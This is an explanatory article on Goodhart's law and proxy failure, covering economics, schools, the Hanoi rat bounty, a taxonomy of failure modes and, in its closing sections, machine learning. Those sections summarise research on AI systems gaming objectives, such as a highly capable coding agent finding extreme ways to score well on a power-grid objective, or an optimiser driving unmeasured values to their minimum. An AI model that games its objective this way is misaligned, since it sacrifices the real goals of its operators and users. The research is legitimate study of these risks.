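# Goodhart's law in politics, economics and science, and what more efficient AI could do to it

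## Measures, goals and the first statements of the law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people are rewarded for raising it. When a school authority uses test scores to measure learning, for example, teachers whose jobs depend on the scores begin to teach to the test. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who stated a narrower version in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from an article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). Scholars in management, psychology and macroeconomics reached similar conclusions around the time of Goodhart's paper or earlier, though their claims were not all the same.

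### The rats of Hanoi

The usual illustration is a colonial pest-control scheme in Hanoi, which the historian Michael Vann described in an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. In 1902 bubonic plague was spreading along Asia's shipping and rail routes, and the city's French administration feared that it would arrive there next. Researchers had shown that rat fleas carry the disease. Brown rats had colonised the city's new sewers, and French residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. The Vietnamese sewer workers refused to hunt rats underground and went on strike, and officials put a bounty on the animals. According to *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), the city at first paid rat catchers for whole corpses. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, it paid for tails instead, at one cent each,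 and let anyone take part.

Vann's file holds about a hundred identical forms recording the daily kill in two districts from April to July. The count starts at a few hundred a day and soon reaches the thousands. Daily counts between 7,000 and 14,000 were not uncommon, and the highest passed 20,000. Yet live rats without tails began appearing around the city. After three months officials discovered that residents were farming rats by cutting off their tails, claiming the money and releasing the animals to breed. Others were smuggling rats into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region.

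John and colleagues describe the arrangement with four terms, defined broadly enough to fit very different cases. The *goal* is what someone wants to bring about, here a smaller rat population. The *proxy* is the observable measure that stands in for the goal, here the number of tails. The *regulator* is the person, institution or process that uses the proxy to steer others, here the colonial government. The *agents* are those whom the regulator rewards or selects by the proxy, here the people with tails to sell. Neither regulators nor agents need to be human or have intentions. A peahen that picks the mate with the showiest plumage is a regulator, and the peacocks are her agents. One party can also be both regulator and agent, like a department head who steers her staff by their figures while her superiors steer her by hers. The table compares Hanoi with five other cases that John and colleagues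 discuss.

| Setting | Regulator | Goal | Proxy | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Tails delivered | Residents |
| Schools | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Test scores, grades | Teachers, schools |
| Research | Funders, universities | Good research | Publication metrics | Researchers, laboratories |
| Politics | The election | Good government | Votes, popularity | Parties, politicians |
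| Web search | Search provider | Relevant results | Rank given by the search algorithm | Websites |
| Mate choice | Peahens | Healthy offspring | Plumage | Peacocks |

*Proxy failure* occurs when a proxy diverges from its goal because agents are pursuing the proxy. It can be partial, as some of the tails in 1902 presumably did come from rats killed in Hanoi. *Gaming* is deliberate proxy failure, in which agents raise the proxy by means that do not serve the goal. How far gaming goes depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how effectively agents push the proxy up, and on *friction*, the costs, delays and scruples that hold them back. A rat farm, for example, needs space, feed, time for the litters to grow and an owner willing to cheat the police.

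The extent of the scheme's failure is less certain than the retellings suggest. John and colleagues report that the rat population surged at the end of the programme because people released their now worthless rats. Vann's short account to Franceschini ends differently, with officials concluding that quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and seizing corpses worked better, and with those measures angering the public. Nobody could count the living rats, so any statement about their total is an inference, but the evidence for the farms and the smuggling is stronger.

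A social psychologist, commenting on the article in the same journal, disputes the usual reading that the flaw lay in counting dead rats. The commentator argues that the administration was chasing an impossible goal, a new France in Asia, and that French sewers in a tropical climate made a perfect home for rats. On this view, the residents who sold farmed tails had found a way to keep everyone happy under rules that nobody could fulfil, and were not cynical profiteers. The commentator cites an experiment in which participants could earn money by misreporting a coin flip, and did so only when the instructions struck them as an arbitrary imposition rather than clear and fair. Vann takes a similar view in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, describing "the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful". The objection concerns why the rats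 survived and what motivated the residents. The farms still depended on the payment for tails, since few people in Hanoi would otherwise have had a reason to raise rats.

A better-known version of the story has cobras in place of rats. In it, the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, residents bred cobras for the money, and the breeders released the snakes when the government cancelled the bounty. The German economist Horst Siebert named a 2001 book after the story, and "cobra effect" became a common name for an incentive that makes a problem worse. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) and The Juggernaut's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* both report that there is little historical evidence for the story.

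*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* is the most detailed check of the cobra story, though it was written by an Indian snake-rescue organisation, the Friends of Snakes Society, rather than a historian. It relies on newspapers and government files, mainly from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so it cannot rule out an episode in Delhi. Madras began to pay two annas per venomous snake in 1872, and the monthly count rose from 74 in March of that year to 425,057 a year later. In May 1873 the government restricted the reward to cobras and halved it. That September a newspaper mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it in the same sentence because the scrubland held more wild snakes than anyone could catch. By 1877 officials in Bombay were opposing higher rewards because they thought these would encourage breeding, though they cited no case of it.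 Ten years later the government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the rumour, and its secretary called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". He suspected that the rumour came from people who gathered snake eggs and kept them until they hatched. The snake-rescue group found no contemporary record of a breeding operation or a prosecution, so Hanoi is the safer example.

### Why proxies are hard to avoid

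John and colleagues argue that regulators can seldom reward people for the goal itself, such as fewer rats, instead of a measure such as rat tails.

Part of the trouble is that goals are hard to observe. Hanoi could not continuously count the rats in its sewers. Even a perfect count would not have shown who had earned a cent, because the number of rats depends on what everybody in the city does. Each resident could also have left the work to the neighbours. A dead rat, by contrast, can be credited to the person who hands it in.

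Consequences are also hard to predict. To design a proxy that never diverges from its goal, people would have to foresee every way agents might raise the proxy and how each would affect the goal. The officials would have had to foresee the farms, the smuggling and whatever followed. John and colleagues compare the task to that of Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the complete present state of the world and computes its future.

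Their remaining, more abstract reason is that consistent choices can be represented by numbers. Suppose a regulator has to choose which school gets money or which applicant gets a post. Its choices are consistent if it can compare any two options and if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A finite set of options can then be ranked from worst to best, and each option can be given a number v such that v(A) > v(B) exactly when the regulator prefers A to B. The number may summarise a lot of information, and nobody has to write it down. A funder that picks a hospital with short waits over one with few infections has still implicitly weighed waiting times against infections. Not every goal can be represented this way. Kenneth Arrow showed in the early 1950s that, with three or more options, no method meeting a few modest conditions will always turn individual citizens'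 rankings into one consistent ranking for society.

Expert judgement does not fully solve the problem, because a panel that reads applicants' papers instead of counting them still rewards whatever impresses the panel. Some goals may be impossible to measure. The social psychologist who objected to the Hanoi example gives justice, liberty and safety as examples, and adds that institutions can survive for a very long time with very loose proxies. Churches have lasted for thousands of years even though religious observance does not guarantee sanctity.

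### What the early authors claimed

The idea behind Goodhart's law is older than its name. John and colleagues list several related ideas, including "goal displacement" in bureaucracies, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1940. In 1956, V. F. Ridgway discussed the problem for managers in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*. He described a public employment agency that rated its interviewers by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers rushed and spent too little time finding people jobs. Ridgway found that using several measures, or combining them into one score, also caused problems. He warned that staff treat a measure as a definition of what matters in their job, even when management collects it only for information.

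Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* gives the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. In such cases, the organisation rewards the wrong thing from the start, often because the right thing is harder to see, so the problem can arise without any measure breaking down.

Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, made a more technical point in a 1975 paper on British attempts to manage the money supply. Economists had estimated statistical relationships from past data, and policymakers hoped to use them to set policy. Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". By a regularity he meant a relationship between quantities that had held while nobody was trying to use it for control.

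Robert Lucas, an American economist, supplied a reason for such collapses in 1976, and it requires no cheating. Forecasters at the time fitted large models to historical data and used them to compare policies. In simplified form, such a model is

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks, and θ for parameters estimated from the past. To try out a new policy, the forecaster changed x and kept θ fixed. Lucas objected that θ describes how people behave, and that people behave according to what they expect the government to do. The parameters therefore depend on the policy rule, λ, and one should write θ(λ). Suppose that past data show low unemployment in years of high inflation, and a government tries to buy jobs with inflation. Once firms and workers expect the inflation they build it into wages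 and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. Economists call this the Lucas critique. It is a claim about models under a change of policy, and nobody in it need be chasing a target.

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more decision-makers use a social indicator, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's sentence is only about a relationship that stops being usable. Campbell warned that the thing people cared about may suffer too. He accepted that achievement tests can be good indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence. When scores become the aim, they stop showing what pupils know and also distort the teaching. Jeffery Rodamar traces versions of Campbell's law back to 1969, which would make it older than Goodhart's.

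The slogan came out of a debate about accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated Goodhart's law as "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern took the law from Hoskin and gave it its present form a year later, so the wording is partly his. Her article, which grew out of a lecture at Girton College, Cambridge, in March 1997, was about the auditing of universities. Cambridge had undergone an academic audit in 1992. One of her examples was the British upper second-class degree, or "2.1", which distinguishes less between graduates as it becomes the expected result.

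Her sentence is much broader than Goodhart's, which covered only regularities observed in data and used by authorities for control. Hers applies to any measure and any target, even if no one has established that the measure tracks something else. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, the slogan is false, since a runner can make a four-minute mile her target without making the stopwatch less accurate. John and colleagues prefer the term "proxy failure", modelled on "market failure", which does not imply complete failure. They hold that pressure on a proxy may or may not make it diverge from the goal. They separately propose that one mechanism lies behind all these laws.

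### Neighbouring problems

Many plans go wrong for reasons unrelated to Goodhart's law. The French built sewers in Hanoi in the 1890s to fight disease, with the unintended consequence that rats moved in. Nobody was paid according to the length of sewer built, and a better measure would not have kept the rats out.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A paper mill that pollutes a river harms the villages downstream, yet its profit may still accurately measure what its owners want, which is profit. But if a society treats profit as a proxy for general prosperity, as John and colleagues suggest markets in effect do, the pollution is one case in which the proxy diverges from the goal.

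In plain fraud, the reported number is false. Friends of Snakes Society mentions colonial officials who falsified the records of wildlife bounties. An honest recount would have exposed them, whereas a recount in Hanoi would have found every tail present. Some cases are harder to classify. A smuggler who passed off a country rat as a Hanoi rat deceived the police, although the number of tails was correct. A reward large enough to make people farm rats will also make some of them lie about the count, so farming and fraud often occur together.

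## How a measure comes apart from its goal

Suppose an education authority wants pupils to learn and judges its schools by their average test scores. The scores can diverge from learning even if every teacher and pupil is honest. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The first two can occur even if the authority only selects schools with high scores. The causal kind starts when the authority changes something in the schools, and the adversarial kind when somebody with other aims does. Several kinds can occur in the same school.

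### Picking out the highest scores

A test score depends partly on what pupils know and partly on luck, such as a lenient marker or a question that the class happened to practise the day before. The schools with the highest scores therefore tend to be both good and lucky. This is the *regressional* mechanism. To see how large the effect is, write the score as

U = G + e

where U is the proxy (the score), G the goal (learning) and e the error (luck). Count all three as distances from the average, so that each has a mean of zero, and assume that G and e are independent and follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. The expected learning in a school with score u is then

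E[G | U = u] = u × var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

where var stands for the variance, a measure of spread. The fraction is the slope of the straight line that best predicts learning from scores. In general, that slope is the covariance of G and U divided by the variance of U. Because luck is unrelated to learning, the covariance is simply var(G), and the variance of U is var(G) + var(e).

If learning and luck have equal variances, the slope is one half, so a score of 3 implies expected learning of 1.5. If the variance of luck is three times as large, expected learning is only 0.75. With both variances at 1, a school that scores 3 has less than a 2 per cent chance of real learning at 3 or above. Luck on the next test is independent of luck on the first, so the school's expected score drops to 1.5. An authority that had praised the school as a model might conclude that it had got worse, although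 the school had not changed.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it occurs with every inexact measure. Under the assumptions above, it is also the mildest. Expected learning is 1.5 at schools that score 3 and 1 at schools that score 2, so the authority overestimates learning at the highest-scoring schools but is still right to choose them.

The *extremal* mechanism applies to scores far outside the range in which anybody has compared them with learning. In one version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, a rule is roughly right for ordinary cases but wrong further out. Suppose that learning G depends on the score U as G = U − U²/20, and that every school the authority has studied scored between 0 and 2 points above average. At 2 points learning is 1.8, and the straight line G = 0.9U fits the whole range closely. The authority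 then finds a school 10 points above average and expects learning of 9, but the true figure is 5. The squared term, which is at most 0.2 in the schools studied and so was too small to notice, is 5 at this score.

In the other version, a change of regime, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes beyond some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A school test has a similar limit at full marks. A class that has just mastered the syllabus and a class two years ahead both score 100 per cent, so the scores don't show which has learned more.

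### Changing what happens in the schools

The authority can break the link between scores and learning by acting on its schools, even if it understands that link perfectly. The *causal* mechanism covers three such actions.

The authority may weaken the correlation between two measures by changing a factor that affects both. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose results correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests in general. If each result is the sum of this general skill and an independent component with the same variance, the correlation between the tests is 0.5. Training that halves the variance in skill reduces the correlation to one third, and training that brings all pupils to the same level of skill reduces it to zero. The pupils may be no worse off, but the authority can no longer learn as much about one result from the other.

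The authority may also interfere with a step between learning and the score. Pupils who understand history tend to write fluent answers, which examiners reward. If the authority hands out model essays to memorise, everybody writes fluently and the marks no longer depend on understanding. Or the authority may change the score directly, for instance by adding marks to weak papers. That doesn't improve learning, and it makes the marks less useful as evidence of it.

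In the *adversarial* mechanism, the interference comes from an agent whose aims differ from the regulator's. The most familiar form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect after the snake story, begins when the regulator attaches a reward to the proxy. The agent then adds the proxy to its old goal and looks for a factor that raises the proxy but that the regulator overlooked, often because that factor had never varied before. For example, head teachers had no reason to hand out test questions in advance when nothing depended on the results, so scores from those years cannot show what happens when one does. An agent can also raise the proxy by selection alone. A head teacher who keeps the weakest pupils at home on test day raises the average without changing anyone's mark.

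Agents can exploit a proxy even when the regulator offers them nothing for it. Manheim and Garrabrant name this case after Campbell's law and model it with two equations:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The regulator's measure M_R is its goal G_R plus an error X. The agent favours situations with a high M_A, which is its own goal G_A multiplied by the same error. For example, a software company might want the authority to buy its teaching programme for every school. The company knows which schools score above their pupils' real knowledge (a high X) and gives those schools the programme free. The authority then studies the top-scoring schools, finds the programme in an unusual number of them and buys it for every school, though it may have taught pupils nothing.

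### Effort that goes elsewhere

Economists have focused more on a less dramatic problem, in which agents work honestly but put too much effort into what the regulator measures. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for jobs that combine measured and unmeasured tasks.

In a simple example, a teacher has eight hours a week to divide between skills that a test covers and skills it omits, such as arguing a case aloud. Pupils' learning of each kind equals the square root of the hours she spends on it, so the first hours add the most. Total learning is the sum of the two, but the test score reflects only the tested skills.

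| Arrangement | Hours on tested skills | Hours on untested skills | Test score | Total learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Bonus for scores, same total hours | 7 | 1 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Bonus for scores, extra hours on tested skills | 9 | 4 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

Without a bonus, a teacher who cares about learning splits her time evenly between tested and untested skills. If a bonus leads her to move three hours to the tested skills, the score rises by about a third and total learning falls by about 9 per cent. She has not cheated, and her pupils have become better at what the test covers. But if the bonus persuades her to work five extra hours on the tested skills without taking time from the others, both the score and total learning rise. The harm therefore depends on whether the tasks compete for the same time and attention. When they do, and the regulator cannot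 measure the neglected one, a weaker bonus or none may work better. According to John and colleagues, the risk of proxy failure explains why so many firms pay fixed wages instead of paying for measured performance, an old puzzle in this literature.

In a 2002 article on incentive contracts, George Baker described the distortion in a measure as an angle. For a test meant to measure learning, one axis of a diagram can show effort on ordinary teaching and the other effort on test drill. One arrow points in the direction that raises learning fastest, and another in the direction that raises the score fastest. Effort aimed at the score adds less to learning as the angle between the arrows widens, and at 90 degrees it adds nothing.

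Suppose that a unit of teaching adds 2 to learning and 1 to the score, while a unit of drill adds 1 to learning and 2 to the score. The arrows are then (2, 1) and (1, 2), the cosine of the angle is 4/5, and the angle is about 37 degrees. The authority pays the teacher b for each point of score, and her effort costs her half the sum of the squares of the two efforts. Her best choice is b units of teaching and 2b units of drill. Learning minus the cost of her effort comes to

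4b − 2.5b²

which is highest, at 1.6, when b = 0.8. If the authority could pay for learning itself, it would set the rate at 1 and achieve 2.5. The ratio of the two results, 0.64, is the square of the cosine. Above a rate of 1.6 the extra effort costs more than all the learning is worth. With arrows of the same length and a wider angle, the best rate is lower still, and at 90 degrees it is zero. John and colleagues report the general form of this result, that more scope for distortion calls for weaker incentives. They also repeat Baker's example of Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that paid its typists by the keystroke. Some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

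Scores and learning can be closely correlated even when the angle is large. Both may be high in rich neighbourhoods and low in poor ones, whatever the teachers do. That would produce a strong correlation across the authority's schools, even if the easiest way for a teacher to raise scores did nothing for learning.

### Selection without gaming

A proxy can also diverge from its goal when nobody responds to the reward. Suppose half of all schools teach by drill and half by discussion, and the teachers sincerely believe in their methods and never change them. The drilling schools score an average of 60 points and the discussion schools 50, although pupils learn more from discussion. Each year the authority replaces all its schools with copies of the existing ones, in proportion to their scores. The ratio of drilling schools to discussion schools then grows by a factor of 1.2 a year, reaching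 about 6 to 1 after ten years and 38 to 1 after twenty. As a result, average scores rise while average learning falls.

John and colleagues argue that natural selection can work this way. Some marsupials bear more young than they have teats, and the newborns must race to reach one. In 1920 a biologist reported 18 newborn Virginia opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed serves as a proxy for health, and the slowest die. Marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and John and colleagues suggest that a weak infant with well-developed forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly. The opossum count shows that newborns compete, but not that unhealthy ones win. If they do, it is because earlier infants with strong forearms survived and passed on the trait. Selection can spread poor research methods in the same way, even if no scientist intends to do careless work.

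### One mechanism or several?

John and colleagues argue that all these cases are one phenomenon, and that pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever two conditions are met. First, the regulator's feedback depends on the proxy and has consequences for the agents, through either reward or selection. Second, the system is complex enough that there are many ways to achieve the proxy while at least partly bypassing the goal.

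In a school, reading might raise both learning and test scores, while open discussion raises only learning and guessing technique raises only scores. The authority rewards high scores because it wants more reading, but the rewards also encourage guessing technique and don't encourage discussion. John and colleagues add that ways to improve only the proxy often seem to be easier for the agent. Agents are likely to find them sooner or later, through deliberate search or blind variation.

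John and colleagues fit the four mechanisms into this scheme by dividing them into two groups. Regressional and extremal failures are errors of inference, in which the world stays the same and the regulator reads too much into a high score. Causal and adversarial failures are problems of control, because somebody changes the world. They regard the adversarial mechanism as a special case of the causal one, in which the regulator and the agent more obviously have different goals. The division between the two groups is not sharp, since a faulty inference has real effects once the regulator acts on it, for example by sending more pupils to a school that was merely lucky.

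The scheme helps identify where a proxy might fail, but it gives little idea of how badly. John and colleagues expect failure to become more likely as a system grows more complex, but acknowledge that this still needs rigorous testing. They also say it is unclear what a formal model of their common mechanism would look like.

The pressure does not always lead to failure. Some proxies have such a tight causal link to the goal that agents cannot fake them. Others inflate but remain informative, as when every school's score rises and the ranking stays correct. John and colleagues emphasize that competition acting on the regulator itself can also limit proxy failure. In their example, a company's managers reward the sales department for revenue, while the department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The staff shorten their calls to make more of them, and sales suffer.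 Managers have a strong reason to correct this, because a company that lets such problems grow will eventually go bankrupt. A public education authority does not face that threat, which fits John and colleagues' suggestion that proxy failure can persist, and spread further, where regulators face few constraints.

However, competition is an imperfect safeguard. An institution that tries to repair a failing proxy can lose out to its competitors, which can keep the proxy in use. John and colleagues recount that Princeton University tried on its own to halt grade inflation. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy.

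### Objections and replies

The article by John and colleagues appeared with 20 commentaries and a reply. One commentator argued that an account built on goals and agents cannot be fully general. If proxy failure also occurs where nobody intends anything, it must rest on something more basic than intention, and whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on whose perspective one takes. Addictive drugs, for example, act on the brain's dopamine system, which helps determine what a person pursues. This may ruin the addict's long-term plans even though the dopamine system is working as it should. The commentator proposed describing such cases as two control systems that adjust to each other, and judging the outcome from the standpoint of the larger system that contains both.

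John and colleagues welcomed the comparison with engineering but replied that the target state of a control system is itself a goal. They also denied that the larger system always provides the right standpoint. A company that profits from addictive products may succeed by the market's standards, but its customers may have good reason to put their own goals first.

Jonathan Bartlett, a theoretical biologist, complained that the article gives no objective method for deciding what goals a natural system has. He also thought it overstates what selection can do, since selection can eliminate bad proxies but cannot create new ones. Another commentator, Nonacs, questioned the peacock example. If a peahen's real goal is to have offspring that succeed, and showy sons attract more mates, then choosing a showy father serves that goal and nothing has failed. John and colleagues answered that no single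 goal is the correct one, and that failure exists only relative to a chosen regulator, goal and agent.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test. An analyst who chooses the goal after seeing the outcome can describe almost any success as a failure. This is less of a problem when institutions state their goals in advance, as an education authority does when it publishes a curriculum.

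The psychologist Bruce Burns raised a different doubt by comparing proxies with mental shortcuts. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This proxy can mislead, but it does not seem to get worse with use. Burns suggested this is because a person's memory has no goals that conflict with the person's own. On his view, the tails might have worked reasonably well as a proxy in Hanoi if the residents had cared as much as the officials about getting rid of rats, so the remedy may be to align people's goals instead of improving the proxy. John and colleagues agreed that shared goals help where they exist, but maintained that a proxy can fail even when agents are unsophisticated. The example of the drilling schools supports them on this point, because the sincere teachers want exactly what the authority wants, and selection by test scores still favours the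 wrong schools.

Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers wanted the theory to include deliberate misunderstandings. Their example is a child who is told to put the tablet down, lays it on a table and keeps watching videos. John and colleagues were reluctant to extend the theory that far. They preferred to define a proxy as a single number because this let them connect it to the mathematics of optimisation.

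John and colleagues conceded that a proxy can fail for reasons other than the one they had described. They now distinguish *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy misses the goal for reasons unrelated to its pursuit, from *closed* proxy failure, in which the pursuit itself makes the proxy worse. One commentator had criticised quotas for women in positions of power, partly because they do nothing for the millions of women outside the institutions that adopt them. John and colleagues class this as an open failure, which wider use of the proxy might fix, whereas relying more heavily on a proxy tends to make a closed failure worse.

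Open and closed failures can be hard to tell apart. Some commentators noted that psychologists often use test scores without enough evidence that the scores measure the trait in question. John and colleagues call this an open failure if the trait is hard to observe, but a closed one if competition to publish pushes researchers towards simple scores.

The regressional mechanism is also hard to classify. Selecting the top scorers does not make the test less accurate, and in the example with equal variances the slope is one half at every score. But the gap between the score and expected learning grows, from 0.5 at a score of 1 to 1.5 at a score of 3. If luck is the only problem, the authority can correct for it by halving each school's distance from the average. Once teachers start drilling for the test, that correction is no longer reliable, because the authority worked it out from scores that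 nobody was yet trying to raise.

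## When pursuing a measure makes the goal worse

An education authority that picks the top schools on a noisy test will overestimate them, but it will still choose better schools than it would at random. With other proxies, raising the measure past some point makes the goal worse. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, named this the strong version of Goodhart's law in November 2022. He wrote that if people optimise a measure effectively, "the thing it is designed to measure will grow worse". Under the weak version, the goal only stops improving.

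Whether pursuing a measure has made the goal worse depends on the comparison. Suppose average learning rises from 4 to 6 as schools pursue test scores, then falls to 5. Pupils know less than they did at the peak but more than they did at the start, so the authority gained from using the scores but should have stopped sooner. Sohl-Dickstein had a worse outcome in mind, in which the goal ends up far below where it started. The authority would then have been better off without the scores, unless it could have stopped in time.

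### The comparison with overfitting

Sohl-Dickstein arrived at the strong version by starting from overfitting, a familiar problem in machine learning. Suppose developers train a program to recognise animals in photographs. They want it to work on new photographs but can only train it on the ones they have, so they use accuracy on the training photographs as the proxy. At first both accuracies rise, say to 85 per cent. Further training then raises the proxy to 99 per cent. If accuracy on new photographs rises to 87 per cent, the program has overfitted in the ordinary sense, because the proxy has improved more than the goal. If it falls to 80 per cent, the strong version applies. The regressional mechanism can explain a gap between proxy and goal, since a program that does best on one set of photographs probably does so partly by luck, but it cannot explain why accuracy on new photographs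 should fall.

To show what can cause a fall, Sohl-Dickstein fitted three curves to the same ten points. The first had 4 parameters, or adjustable numbers, too few to pass through every point, so it ran smoothly between them. The second had 10 parameters, just enough to hit every point. As a rule only one setting of ten parameters does this, and it can make the curve swing wildly between the points. The third had 10,000 parameters. Countless settings then hit every point, and standard fitting methods tend to settle on one with small values, which here gave a smooth curve. Both larger models fitted the ten points perfectly, but only the middle-sized one, with 10 parameters, made extremely poor predictions elsewhere.

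Schools offer a rough parallel. A badly organised school cannot drill its pupils for every likely test question. A school with just enough time for the drill has to drop everything else, while a school with ample time can drill its pupils and still teach the rest. But nobody has worked out how to count an institution's parameters, so nobody can tell whether a given school system resembles the curve with 4, 10 or 10,000 parameters. The figure also varies the size of the model, whereas Goodhart's law concerns how hard people pursue the proxy, and a school can get better at raising scores without gaining any spare time.

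Overfitting also differs from many standard cases of Goodhart's law, in which people such as teachers and rat catchers have aims of their own and look for ways around the measure. The ten points stay fixed while the curve bends towards them. Very large models often do solve overfitting in machine learning, but Sohl-Dickstein himself called it a terrible idea to repair institutions by making them ever better at pursuing misaligned goals.

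Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about the most capable agents. They model an AI system that knows its environment thoroughly and chooses the strategy that scores best on a fixed objective based only on outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, the right amount of capability produces valuable outcomes, and extreme capability leads to catastrophe. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acted at random, the operators would accept almost none of its proposed changes, but a supremely capable agent could find extreme ways to score well.

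The two results differ in where the missing information about the goal comes from. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the objective contains too little information about what its designers want, and they would need to add an impractically large amount to make it safe. Greater skill does not supply that information. In the curve-fitting example, the fitting method supplies it because it happens to favour smooth curves, which are good guesses. Extra capacity therefore helps when it is combined with a bias towards what people wanted. A sales department that gets better at hitting its targets has no such built-in bias towards its customers' interests.

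### Scarce resources

A more direct explanation for why the goal gets worse is that resources are limited and the proxy leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation. In the model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but a constraint limits how much of everything they can have at once. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. An optimiser (the "robot") maximises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

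Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 18. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers optimise only those two. As they shift resources evenly towards these, the site can pass through the best allocation, but it does not stop there because revenue and engagement can still rise. If no value can fall below zero, the site ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

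Maximising the proxy pushes diversity to its minimum. As long as diversity is above that minimum, the site can give up a little of it, use the freed attention to earn more revenue, and raise the proxy further. The same reasoning applies to every attribute the proxy leaves out, so complete optimisation pushes them all to their lowest values.

The teacher with eight hours a week faces the same trade-off. If she cared only about test scores, she would spend all eight hours on tested skills, and total learning would fall from 4 to √8, or about 2.83. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies once there is no slack left, so it would not cover a bonus that only led her to work extra hours.

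Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that whether pushing the unmentioned attributes to their minimum is bad depends on how low the minimum is and how much the attributes matter. They therefore add a condition called compactness. For any level of value, however low, the states that satisfy the constraint and are worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if somebody keeps changing the world in one direction, the result must eventually become unaffordable or worse than the chosen level. Under this condition, maximising the proxy pushes total value below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the condition. If each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value, and eventually almost none, large gains in revenue cannot make up for ever larger losses in well-being.

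### Worse than what?

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to test this condition. Let x be the amount of happiness in the world and y the amount of beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. The goal is x + y, and limited resources impose the constraint

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best achievable state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty. Then 2^x = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the goal is worth about 6.64. Now suppose nobody can measure beauty, and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. It ends with no beauty and 2^x = 19, so x and the value of the goal are both about 4.25.

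Whether this is a loss depends on the world's starting state. The table assumes that the optimiser uses up any spare resources before it cuts into beauty.

| Starting state (x, y) | Goal at the start | Highest value on the way | Goal at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In both rows, the goal rises while there are spare resources and falls once happiness can grow only by reducing beauty. The world that starts at (3, 3) ends up worse than it began, while the one that starts at (2, 2) loses most of its gain but still ends slightly better.

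The second row is the basis of Neth's first objection to compactness. The example satisfies the condition, yet maximising the proxy still gives a better result than doing nothing. The damage is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, happiness would end at about 4.32 and the goal at −5.68, far below either starting point. Compactness guarantees harm only if the lowest possible values are low enough, and in a real case they may not be.

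His other objection is that compactness excludes cases in which pursuing the proxy clearly does harm. It requires that things can get worse without limit. Suppose we replace the goal x + y with

1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which ranks all states in the same order but never falls below zero. The condition now fails, since every affordable state is worth at least zero and these states do not form a bounded set. Yet equal amounts of happiness and beauty are still best, and maximising happiness still leads to the same inferior state.

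Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy pushes all omitted features to their minimum, so under this condition it can never reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from either starting point, but Actual Balance only from (3, 3).

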